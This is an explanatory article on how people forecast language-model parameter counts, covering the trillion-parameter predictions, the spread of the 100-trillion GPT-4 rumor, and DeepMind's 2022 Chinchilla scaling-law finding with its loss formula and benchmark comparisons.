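Henighan and colleagues found the same kind of crossing in models of small images and suggested another explanation. Larger models learn more from a single pass through their data, and at some size they might learn nearly all they can from it in one pass. The compute curve would then bend and follow the floor. If so, the researchers wrote, the best balance between model size and data might eventually change. The recommended balance changed in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens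 should grow in equal proportions.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 used more than a third of the compute at the predicted crossing and had about a sixth of the parameters. Le Scao and colleagues calculated that Megatron-Turing NLG, announced in October 2021, took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the compute predicted for the crossing. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have been at the upper limit of the stated margin of error, and one with 100 trillion would have been ten times beyond that limit.

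## Projections of trillion-parameter models and the GPT-4 rumor

Between 2020 and early 2023, investors, chip makers and journalists predicted when language models would reach 10 trillion or 100 trillion parameters. Most extrapolated from past model sizes without estimating how much text or compute such a model would need. Chip makers also announced machines with enough memory for 100 trillion parameters, and readers could easily mistake these announcements for news of a coming model.

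### Ten trillion parameters by 2021

In one of the first dated forecasts, the technology investors Benaich and Hogarth (2020) predicted in their annual review of AI, *State of AI Report 2020*, that within a year "we see the first 10 trillion parameter model." They gave no growth rate or training budget for the prediction. Ten trillion parameters is 57 times the size of GPT-3, so models would have had to grow about 21-fold a year from GPT-3's announcement to reach it by October 2021.

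When Hogarth and Benaich (2021) reviewed the prediction in *State of AI Report*, they restated it as the first 10-trillion-parameter "dense" model, a condition the original did not include. They cited Microsoft's demonstration that it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters, but added that it was unclear whether such models could learn better representations than existing ones. Their current scorecard, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), grades the forecast a hit, citing the same demonstration without the caveat.

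That grade is too generous. Microsoft showed that its software could handle a model of that size, which is much less than training one to a useful standard. The largest dense language model in October 2021, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters, about a nineteenth of the predicted number. The prediction was more accurate as originally worded, because it did not exclude sparse models, and Alibaba's sparse M6-10T reached 10 trillion parameters in the same month as the review.

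By 2022 the State of AI Report's forecasts had moved from parameters to data. One predicted that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model from that year. The report's scorecard marks this prediction as correct too, because GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 13 trillion tokens, roughly 9.3 times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. OpenAI has not confirmed GPT-4's token count.

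### Nvidia's 100 trillion by 2023

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made a bolder forecast in his keynote at the company's conference on April 12, 2021. An Nvidia slide captioned "100 TRILLION PARAMETERS MODELS BY 2023" plots seven language models on a logarithmic scale, from ELMo, with 94 million parameters, to GPT-3.

In Rev's *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12* (2021), Huang said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months. He said Nvidia expected "multi-trillion parameter models by next year" and models with more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023. Ryan Smith's *The NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Live Blog* (2021) includes only the first of these two forecasts.

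A doubling every two and a half months is 28-fold growth a year, almost three times the tenfold rate that most people quoted. The rate comes from comparing the first and last models on the slide. GPT-3 was announced 27 months after ELMo, which dates from February 2018, and has about 1,860 times as many parameters. Huang also said in the speech that GPT-3 was 3,000 times larger than Google's original Transformer after three years, which is 14-fold growth a year, half the rate on the slide.

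The trend had already broken when Huang presented it. At 28-fold growth a year from May 2020, the largest model would have had about 3 trillion parameters by the day of the keynote and 100 trillion by April 2022. But the last point on the chart was GPT-3, which was almost eleven months old. Huang's date makes sense only if growth resumes at that rate from GPT-3's size in April 2021, which gives 100 trillion in March 2023.

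Huang also said in the speech that training a model with 1 trillion parameters would take three to four months on Selene, Nvidia's own supercomputer and then the fifth-fastest in the world. That estimate should have cast doubt on the forecast, because a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would take 25 to 33 years on the same machine, even without any additional text. Huang concluded from the trillion-parameter estimate that the world would need many more of the systems that Nvidia sold.

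The nearer forecast came true only for sparse models. M6-10T had already reached multi-trillion scale by the end of 2021, but no dense language model reached even 1 trillion parameters in 2022. The forecast for 2023 was far too high. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* notes that leading models had not reached 10 trillion parameters, and that their growth reversed in 2023.

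### Machines with room for 100 trillion parameters

Cerebras, a start-up whose chips each take up a whole silicon wafer, announced in August 2021 that a single CS-2 machine could support a model with 120 trillion parameters. According to its press release (Cerebras, 2021), a separate memory unit holds the parameters and streams them onto the chip to compute each layer. During training, the chip sends gradients back and the unit updates the parameters. Customers can therefore add memory without adding computing power.

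Graphcore, a British chip company, went further in March 2022, when it announced a planned machine that would support models with 500 trillion parameters. It promised to deliver the machine, called the Good computer, by 2024 for about $120 million.

| Machine | Memory | Claimed model size | Memory per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-2, smallest memory unit | 4 terabytes | 200 billion | 20 bytes |
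| Cerebras CS-2, largest memory unit | 2,400 terabytes | 120 trillion | 20 bytes |
| Graphcore Good computer | up to 4,000 terabytes | 500 trillion | 8 bytes |

Cerebras's number is based on memory capacity. The company seems to have divided its largest memory by 20 bytes per parameter, the usual requirement for training and the figure Smith and colleagues calculated for Megatron-Turing NLG. Graphcore allowed only 8 bytes per parameter, which is enough to store and run a model. At 20 bytes per parameter, its machine could train a model of about 200 trillion parameters.

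Training time depends on compute rather than storage. Training a dense model with 500 trillion parameters on the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3 would require 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Graphcore's planned machine would have performed just over 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the run would have taken almost three years even at constant full speed. The training data would also have contained less than one token for every thousand parameters.

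Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, was fairly careful about this distinction. In VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021), he described an "ability to support" models of that size, with up to 192 machines working together. He was less careful about the trend, telling VentureBeat that models had grown a thousandfold in two years, while his company's press release said three years. Growth would be 32-fold a year over two years and tenfold a year over three. Both rates depend on counting sparse models, since the largest dense model at the time had 178 billion parameters.

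The press release also quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who said that for language models "the more parameters, the better the results." On that view, a machine for larger models was valuable regardless of how much text they would be trained on.

Neither announcement led to a model of the promised size. Cerebras introduced its next machine, the CS-3, in March 2024. According to The Decoder's *Cerebras WSE-3 enables AI models to be ten times larger than GPT-4*, the company claimed that the CS-3 could train models with up to 24 trillion parameters, a fifth of the earlier number. Graphcore did not deliver the Good computer by 2024. According to Turing Post, SoftBank bought the company that July for a reported $500 million to $600 million, far below its former valuation of $2.8 billion. Graphcore still operates as a SoftBank subsidiary.

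### The brain as a target

Much of the appeal of the number 100 trillion came from comparisons with the human brain. Huang put the brain at about 125 trillion synapses and called the comparison "very loose." Cerebras put the figure at about 100 trillion and described parameters as "synapse equivalents." Graphcore's Simon Knowles spoke of hundreds of trillions of synaptic weights. In AIwire (2022), he compared these with the roughly 1 trillion parameters of the largest models and concluded that two or three more orders of magnitude were needed. He said his company did not know exactly what it would take to surpass the brain.

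These figures differ severalfold, and the number of parameters equivalent to one synapse is also uncertain. Describing one synapse may take several parameters, because synapses differ in strength, in how quickly they recover after use, and in how they respond to chemical signals. If each synapse needed ten parameters, the target would be 1,000 trillion or more.

If a forecaster expects tenfold annual growth, such an error delays the date by only one year. At 2.2-fold growth, the rate for dense models after GPT-3, it delays the date by three years. The comparison also leaves out training. A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses still has to learn their values, and the count doesn't show how much text or experience that takes.

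### Forecasts that did not rely on size alone

Other forecasters used model size as one step in a longer calculation. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did so in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the economy as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from how much computation the brain performs. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's best guess was about 10¹⁵ operations per second, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

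Cotra assumed that an artificial network would probably need about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. She estimated how many parameters such a network would have, how much data it would need, and therefore how much compute the training would take. She then asked when someone could afford that compute. Her other anchors for training compute included the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood and the computation performed by all of evolution.

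Cotra's method gave a probability distribution for the arrival of transformative AI with a median around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. It is too early to judge those dates, and the biological starting point remains disputable. But the method could not produce a date from parameter counts alone, because it also included the cost of training each large model.

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020) examined how much scaling up would improve models' scores on existing tests. He plotted the test scores of the GPT-3 family against their loss, extended the curves, and used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to translate loss into compute. He concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times more compute, and more likely 100,000 to a million times more. A 10,000-fold increase in compute would mean a model with upwards of 17 trillion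 parameters, a little over 100 times as many as GPT-3.

Finnveden therefore tied a model of that size to a budget and a level of performance, not to a particular year. His forecast was too cautious on at least one test, HellaSwag, in which models choose sensible endings for short passages. GPT-3 scored 79%, and GPT-4 scored 95% with an estimated 67 times as much compute. His curves assumed that developers would keep building models in the same way, but developers changed their methods.

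Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year scenario from August 2021, came closest on size. For 2022, he imagined models about as large as GPT-3 but trained on images and better data. For 2023, he expected the largest to have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. For 2024, he expected nothing substantially bigger, because companies would spend their money refining their models and distilling them (training smaller models to imitate them). The largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

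Half a trillion is well below the total reported for GPT-4 but nearly twice the number of parameters it probably uses for each token. Kokotajlo was right that growth would stall, and if anything he underestimated the change, since Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of 2024 were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4. Kokotajlo published the scenario in the same month that Cerebras announced its machine and the GPT-4 rumor began.

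### How the GPT-4 rumor spread

The rumor started with one remark by Feldman. In August 2021, Will Knight of *Wired* quoted him as saying, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." Feldman added that it would not be ready "for several years." The remark was secondhand, and Feldman was promoting a machine for models of that size.

Alberto Romero, who writes about AI, turned the remark into a headline in September 2021: "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3." He later described what happened in *GPT-4*, an essay in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. In the 2021 article, he quoted Feldman in full, but he dropped "about" from the headline and changed "several years" to "a few years" in his own text. The article reached about 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches. He writes that the only other source at the time was *Wired*.

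Some readers treated the claim as uncertain. A thread on OpenAI's forum repeated Romero's factor of 500 and his "few years" under the title *Rumor*. Its participants were already discussing what such a model could do for them, and one hoped to use it to generate films.

Soon after Romero's article appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contradicted Feldman's remark when asked about it at an online meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. His denial had little effect. He had asked participants not to publish what he said, although some did. Romero did not write until April 2022 that GPT-4 would not have 100 trillion parameters. That article drew about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original, to which he later added a notice.

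The denial led to another rumor, that GPT-4 would have fewer parameters than GPT-3. In *GPT-4 Specs*, a 2023 forum discussion, one participant had read that Altman said this. The participant traced the claim to a Chinese news site that cited the same meetup, but could not find a transcript or recording. If later reports about GPT-4 are right, this rumor was also wrong, and GPT-4 has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3.

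The claim reached its largest audience through charts that showed GPT-3 as a small circle labeled 175 billion beside an enormous one for GPT-4, labeled 100 trillion. Romero had seen one before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they spread much further afterwards, when millions of people had just become interested in language models. Two of the charts together got 5 million views on Twitter. Most posts gave no source for the claim and expressed no doubt about it.

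The expected release date also changed. On a forum for machine learning students, Olano shared the chart, citing a LinkedIn post as its source, and wrote that GPT-4 was expected "within the next few months." That was a reasonable guess by then, but Feldman had given the chart's parameter count for a model several years away, and readers could not tell this from the chart.

In January 2023, an interviewer for the venture-capital newsletter StrictlyVC asked Altman about the chart. According to Futurism, he called the claim "complete bullshit" and said he did not know where the rumors came from. Futurism described the graphs in its subheading as "completely made up." That was inaccurate, since the number could be traced to a named executive's comment to a magazine.

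Romero accepted part of the responsibility in his essay. He had been unable to check Feldman's claim and had taken it at face value because it felt like a scoop. In hindsight, he should have realized from "about" that GPT-4 did not yet have a fixed size, and "several years" was reason to wonder whether Feldman meant a later model. He had expected people to follow the chart back to his article and find the correction, but few did. One reader replied that he had spread the number himself and had now corrected three old posts. The essay does not discuss Feldman's commercial interest in very large models, which was perhaps the best reason for caution.

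### What outsiders learned about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, without stating its size. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, Kahn (2023) asked the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, why. Sutskever answered that "it is simply a competitive environment" and that OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. His colleague Jakub Pachocki confirmed that GPT-4 was larger than its predecessor when he attributed some of its improved accuracy to its increased size and larger amount of training data. He did not say how much larger it was, and OpenAI has never confirmed a number.

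Later that month, the news site Semafor reported 1 trillion parameters, the first figure to be widely repeated. The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters* attributed this to eight anonymous sources. A more cautious follow-up in The Decoder noted that nobody else had confirmed the number and that Semafor's reporter, Reed Albergotti, would not comment on its source or accuracy.

Outsiders also tried to calculate the size. In *GPT-4 Specs*, one participant assumed that each copy of the model ran on a single server with 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. At two bytes per parameter, that gave an upper limit of 343 billion parameters. Others replied that OpenAI might store the parameters at a different precision or keep some outside GPU memory, and might have trained a larger model than the one it served. The first participant thought that if the model was too large for one server, OpenAI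 had more likely split it across several. Another participant combined an estimate of GPT-4's training compute with the 2022 scaling laws and got about 400 billion parameters, with a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. Both calculations treated GPT-4 as a dense model.

In July 2023, Patel and Wong reported in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that GPT-4 was a sparse model with more than 1 trillion parameters. Their analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis became the main source for the figure of about 1.8 trillion. The Decoder later updated its article with a similar leak, which described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts combining eight models of 220 billion parameters each, for a total of 1.76 trillion.

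Patel and Wong supported their claim with an argument about memory bandwidth. To generate each token for one user, a server running a dense model has to read every parameter from memory. Keeping up with a fast reader takes about 33 tokens per second, which for a dense model with 1 trillion two-byte parameters means reading 67 terabytes per second. Eight of Nvidia's newest GPUs could together read only about 27. Patel and Wong put the practical limit for such a server at around 300 billion parameters, yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older GPUs, for 6 cents per 1,000 tokens.

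This argument makes a dense trillion-parameter model unlikely but does not rule it out, since OpenAI could have used more GPUs per copy and accepted higher costs. Other reported figures also suggest that GPT-4 was not such a model. If it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and processed 13 trillion tokens, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives about 270 billion active parameters. The total parameter count would be six to seven times that.

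The outsiders' estimates of 343 and 400 billion parameters are far below the reported total of 1.8 trillion but fairly close to the probable active count of 270 billion, because memory traffic and training compute both depend on active parameters. The circle chart's 100 trillion was more than 50 times the reported total and about 370 times the probable active count.

At its reported size, GPT-4 had less than 2% as many parameters as the brain has synapses by Huang's count. Yet Kahn described a very impressive score on a simulated bar exam, and many people had expected such abilities only from much larger models.

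Altman stopped treating size as the main measure of progress. In April 2023, according to The Decoder, he compared the race for parameters to chip makers' race for faster clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. He thought the era of giant models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, although parameter counts might still rise.

### Forecasts that nobody could score

Seventy people made forecasts for the question *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* on the forecasting website Metaculus. Their median was 1,765 billion parameters, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 1,678 to 1,849 billion. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous because OpenAI had not disclosed the number.

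Participants had probably updated their forecasts after the leak appeared, since the median is almost exactly the leaked figure of eight times 220 billion. The narrow range is therefore not evidence of foresight.

Forecasts of training compute were only slightly better. Tamay (2022) posed the question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* in January 2022, more than a year before the model's release. The community forecast was 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Metaculus resolved the question at 2.1 × 10²⁵ in October 2023. A forecast within a factor of two is good, but here too participants could revise their answers as information came out.

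*If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Barnett, 2022) concerned the same quantity, but Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous. The community forecast was equivalent to 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the previous question's answer. Compute forecasts could therefore be scored only if the question accepted outside estimates.

Forecasters on Metaculus still expect enormous models. The median of 51 forecasts for the largest machine-learning model trained before 2030 was about 1,010 trillion parameters, with a range from 190 trillion to 7,010 trillion. Reaching the median from GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion in March 2023 would require growth of about 2.5-fold a year. But the question covers models of every kind, including recommender systems with their huge embedding tables, so the forecast could be correct without a language model anywhere near that size.

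## The 2022 finding that models were too large for their data

Forecasts of 10 or 100 trillion parameters assumed that developers would keep using most of any additional compute to make models larger. In March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was a poor use of compute. They looked for the combination of parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportions, and that the largest models of the time were several times too big for the compute used to train them.

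### Over 400 training runs

The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used these runs to estimate, in three ways, the best split of compute between model size and training data.

One method compares training curves. The researchers trained models of various sizes, up to about 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, and planned the longest run to be 16 times as long as the shortest. As a run proceeds, its compute rises and its loss falls. At each of 1,500 compute levels, the team found the run with the lowest loss and noted the model's parameter count and how many tokens it had processed. They then fitted power laws to these parameter and token counts.

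Another method fixes the compute in advance. The researchers chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each, giving every model as many tokens as the budget allowed. Loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because models that are too small cannot make good use of so much text and models that are too large get too little of it. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took the model size at its lowest point as the best for that budget.

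Czech, Xu and colleagues report in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) that many laboratories, including Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek, have since adopted this second method. They also show that it has a small built-in error, because the valleys are not exact parabolas. With DeepMind's published exponents, the estimate of the best size is off by about 4% if the tested sizes range from a sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times the optimum. Sampling sizes unevenly around the optimum can increase this error.

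The researchers' last method was to fit a single formula for the loss to the results of all the runs. The table gives the exponents from each method and its estimate of the best model size for the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model.

| Method | N grows as | D grows as | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss across training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion |
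| Equal-compute profiles | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted loss formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion |

All three estimates differ sharply from the 2020 rule, under which N grows as C^0.73. The methods share many training runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be. But the result held when the researchers repeated the equal-compute method on other data, with exponents for N of 0.50 on a different set of web pages and 0.53 on computer code.

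The team also compared the two rules at 10²¹ FLOP. The predicted optimal size was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and 2.86 billion under the new one. They trained one model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model had the lower final loss.

### The loss formula

The fitted formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

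E is the loss that even a perfect model with unlimited text would have, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. More parameters shrink only the second term, and more tokens shrink only the third.

The formula gives these values for Gopher and for a model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

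| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Almost all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size raises the loss by 0.03, and the additional training tokens lower it by 0.09.

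### Deriving the best split

For a fixed budget C, the formula C = 6ND means that every added parameter has to be paid for with fewer tokens. Suppose a developer makes a model 1% larger and trains it on 1% less text. The size term falls by about α percent of its value, and the text term rises by about β percent of its value. Enlarging the model is worthwhile as long as the fall is greater than the rise. At the best split the two are equal:

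α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Calculus gives the same condition, by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The two exponents add up to 1, so if α and β were equal, each exponent would be one half, and both N and D would grow with the square root of compute. The fitted values of α and β, 0.34 and 0.28, are close enough that the exponents are 0.46 and 0.54. The exponents are similar because the returns from adding parameters and adding tokens diminish at similar rates. Ten times as many parameters cut the size term by 54%, and ten times as many tokens cut the text term by 48%. In the 2020 formula, the corresponding cuts were 16% for parameters and 83% for training steps.

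Under the square-root rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much text. With a hundred times the compute, both should increase tenfold. The recommended amount of text doubles with each fourfold increase in compute, compared with each 13-fold increase under the 2020 rule.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

If parameters and training tokens grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues projected from their training curves a ratio of 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for every model size from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters. They did not present 20 as a law, but it became the usual summary of their work.

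The formula's published constants don't fit that summary, because they imply a ratio that rises with size and reaches about 70 at the scale of the models in question. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the discrepancy to an error in the fitting procedure. When they repeated the fit, they got a ratio of about 20, in line with the other two methods. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the result is robust to sizable perturbations.

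With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 120N², and the best size for any budget is

N = √(C/120).

For GPT-3's compute budget, this gives about 1 trillion tokens and 51 billion parameters, less than a third of the model's actual size. For Megatron-Turing NLG's budget, it gives about 85 billion parameters, a sixth of the actual size. Both models had looked too small under the 2020 rule.

LaMDA was closer to the new optimum than the other large models. In the conference version of their paper, Hoffmann and colleagues changed LaMDA's token count from 168 billion to 768 billion. This gives 5.6 tokens per parameter, still little more than a quarter of the recommended ratio.

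### Chinchilla against Gopher

The experiments stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training Gopher had taken almost 200 times as much. To test whether the rule held at that scale, DeepMind trained one more model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. The three methods had estimated the best size at 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team chose 70 billion and trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens.

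Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each is half as wide. Since a layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, Chinchilla is about a quarter of Gopher's size. Both models were trained on the same collection of text, with slightly different proportions of web pages, books and other sources.

The table compares Chinchilla with three larger models. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects. BIG-bench is a varied collection of tasks, and DeepMind used 62 of them. The other benchmarks test, in order, predicting the last word of a passage, choosing a sensible ending, working out what a pronoun refers to, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and recalling facts.

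| Test | Chinchilla (70B) | Gopher (280B) | GPT-3 (175B) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% | – |
| BIG-bench | 65.1% | 54.4% | – | – |
| LAMBADA | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| HellaSwag | 80.8% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| Winogrande | 74.9% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 79.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Natural Questions, with 64 examples | 35.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% | – |

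Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average score was above the 63.4% that a group of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. On BIG-bench, it did worse than Gopher on only four tasks. The gains on common-sense tests were smaller. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Chinchilla tied with Gopher and scored 0.2 points below Megatron-Turing NLG.

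Of the models compared with Chinchilla, only Gopher was trained with roughly the same amount of compute. GPT-3 used about half as much, so its lower scores partly reflect a smaller budget. Megatron-Turing NLG used about one and a half times as much compute as Chinchilla and was more than seven times its size, yet it scored lower on every test in the table for which DeepMind had a result. Differences in training text and question wording make the comparisons with these two models less exact.

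Chinchilla differed even from Gopher in more than model size and training text. It used about 17% more compute by the formula C = 6ND, though the loss formula suggests that this explains only a small part of the improvement. DeepMind had also switched to a better version of the training algorithm and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes clearly lowered the loss on their own. Some of Chinchilla's lead must therefore come from better training methods, but DeepMind did not measure how much at full scale.

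Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include test passages. The researchers warned that this could inflate its scores on predicting text, and put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and question answering, where they considered the risk lower. They had trained each large model only once and had no models of intermediate size to compare. The evidence is still strong, because the smaller model did better on nearly every test, often by a wide margin, and the small experiments had predicted that it would do better.

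### A larger model with a larger budget

A larger model could still outperform Chinchilla if it was trained with more compute. Google's PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters released in April 2022, did so on a range of tasks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, on DeepMind's website, that PaLM had used about five times as much compute as Chinchilla. Their methods predicted that a model with PaLM's size and token count would beat Chinchilla, but that 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would have been a better use of PaLM's compute budget.

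Smaller models also take less computation to run, since the computation per generated token is proportional to N. Chinchilla needs about a quarter as much computation per token as Gopher, and much less memory. If developers follow the new rule, running costs grow only with the square root of training costs. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for a Georgetown University research center, gives the example of a model that costs 100 times more to train but only 10 times more to run.

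### The price of tenfold growth

The new rule raised the compute needed for each further step in a parameter-count extrapolation. A model ten times larger now needed ten times as many tokens, and therefore 100 times the compute, compared with 23 times the compute under the 2020 rule.

Tenfold annual growth in parameter count would thus require training compute to grow 100-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI measured fivefold growth. Even if compute kept getting cheaper at the recent pace, spending would have to grow about 70-fold a year. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train, according to Lohn. Even if spending started at $1 million, a training run would cost more than $340 billion after three years.

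The table shows what models of different sizes would need in order to be compute-optimal. The first three rows come from the training-curve projections of Hoffmann and colleagues, and the last is calculated from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 times |
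| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 400 times |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 41,000 times |
| 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 3.8 million times |

The paper's main text gives 4.2 trillion tokens and 4.41 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 175-billion-parameter model, about 15% more than its table. The equal-compute method also gives somewhat higher requirements, such as 292 trillion tokens for a 10-trillion-parameter model. Despite these differences, the overall finding was that a model the size of GPT-3 needed 12 times the compute OpenAI had used for that size to be optimal. The researchers also thought a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for any budget below 10²⁶ FLOP.

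Lohn estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would have cost about $25 million under the old trend. Training it the way DeepMind recommended would cost about $650 million, although the model would also be much more capable.

Compute-optimal training of a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would take 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 850 times the text that DeepMind had collected for Gopher. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 100-trillion-parameter model would need 2,400 times as much. A compute-optimal dense model trained with the same compute as Grok 4 would have about 2 trillion parameters.

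Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If the center ran at half its peak speed, training the model would take about 50 years. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Czech and colleagues use in their cost estimates, the computation would cost about $1.3 trillion.

If compute grows fivefold a year, parameters grow by a factor of √5, or 2.2, a year under the square-root rule. That happens to match the growth of dense models after GPT-3. The table compares when the largest dense model would reach each size, starting from GPT-3 in May 2020. The last two columns assume compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year.

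| Parameters | Tenfold growth a year | 2020 scaling law | 2022 scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | early 2022 | late 2023 to mid-2024 | late 2026 to early 2028 |
| 100 trillion | early 2023 | late 2025 to autumn 2026 | late 2029 to spring 2031 |

A developer could have built a 100-trillion-parameter model sooner by training it on less text. With the 300 billion tokens customary in 2021, training would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 300 times Chinchilla's compute. Under the loss formula, the model's loss would be 1.95, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.94. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it would do better than Chinchilla, but only about as well as a compute-optimal model trained with twice Chinchilla's compute. Almost all the additional compute would be wasted because the model would have too little text to learn from.

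The figure of 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP is an extrapolation to 400 million times the compute of the largest equal-compute experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew a little more slowly at their higher budgets than a power law predicts, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. If that slowdown continues, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would be the best choice only at an even larger budget.

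## Why the two scaling laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.50 in 2022. Researchers have since reproduced both exponents with the same training text and the same kind of model, so differences in text or model design don't explain the disagreement. Most of the gap came from how Kaplan and colleagues ran and measured their smallest experiments, which means the 2022 revision mainly corrected an error.

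### The learning-rate schedule

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate gradually during a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned the decline over about 130 billion tokens for every model and measured the loss along the way. After 10 billion tokens the rate had hardly fallen, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look worse than they were and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of training text.

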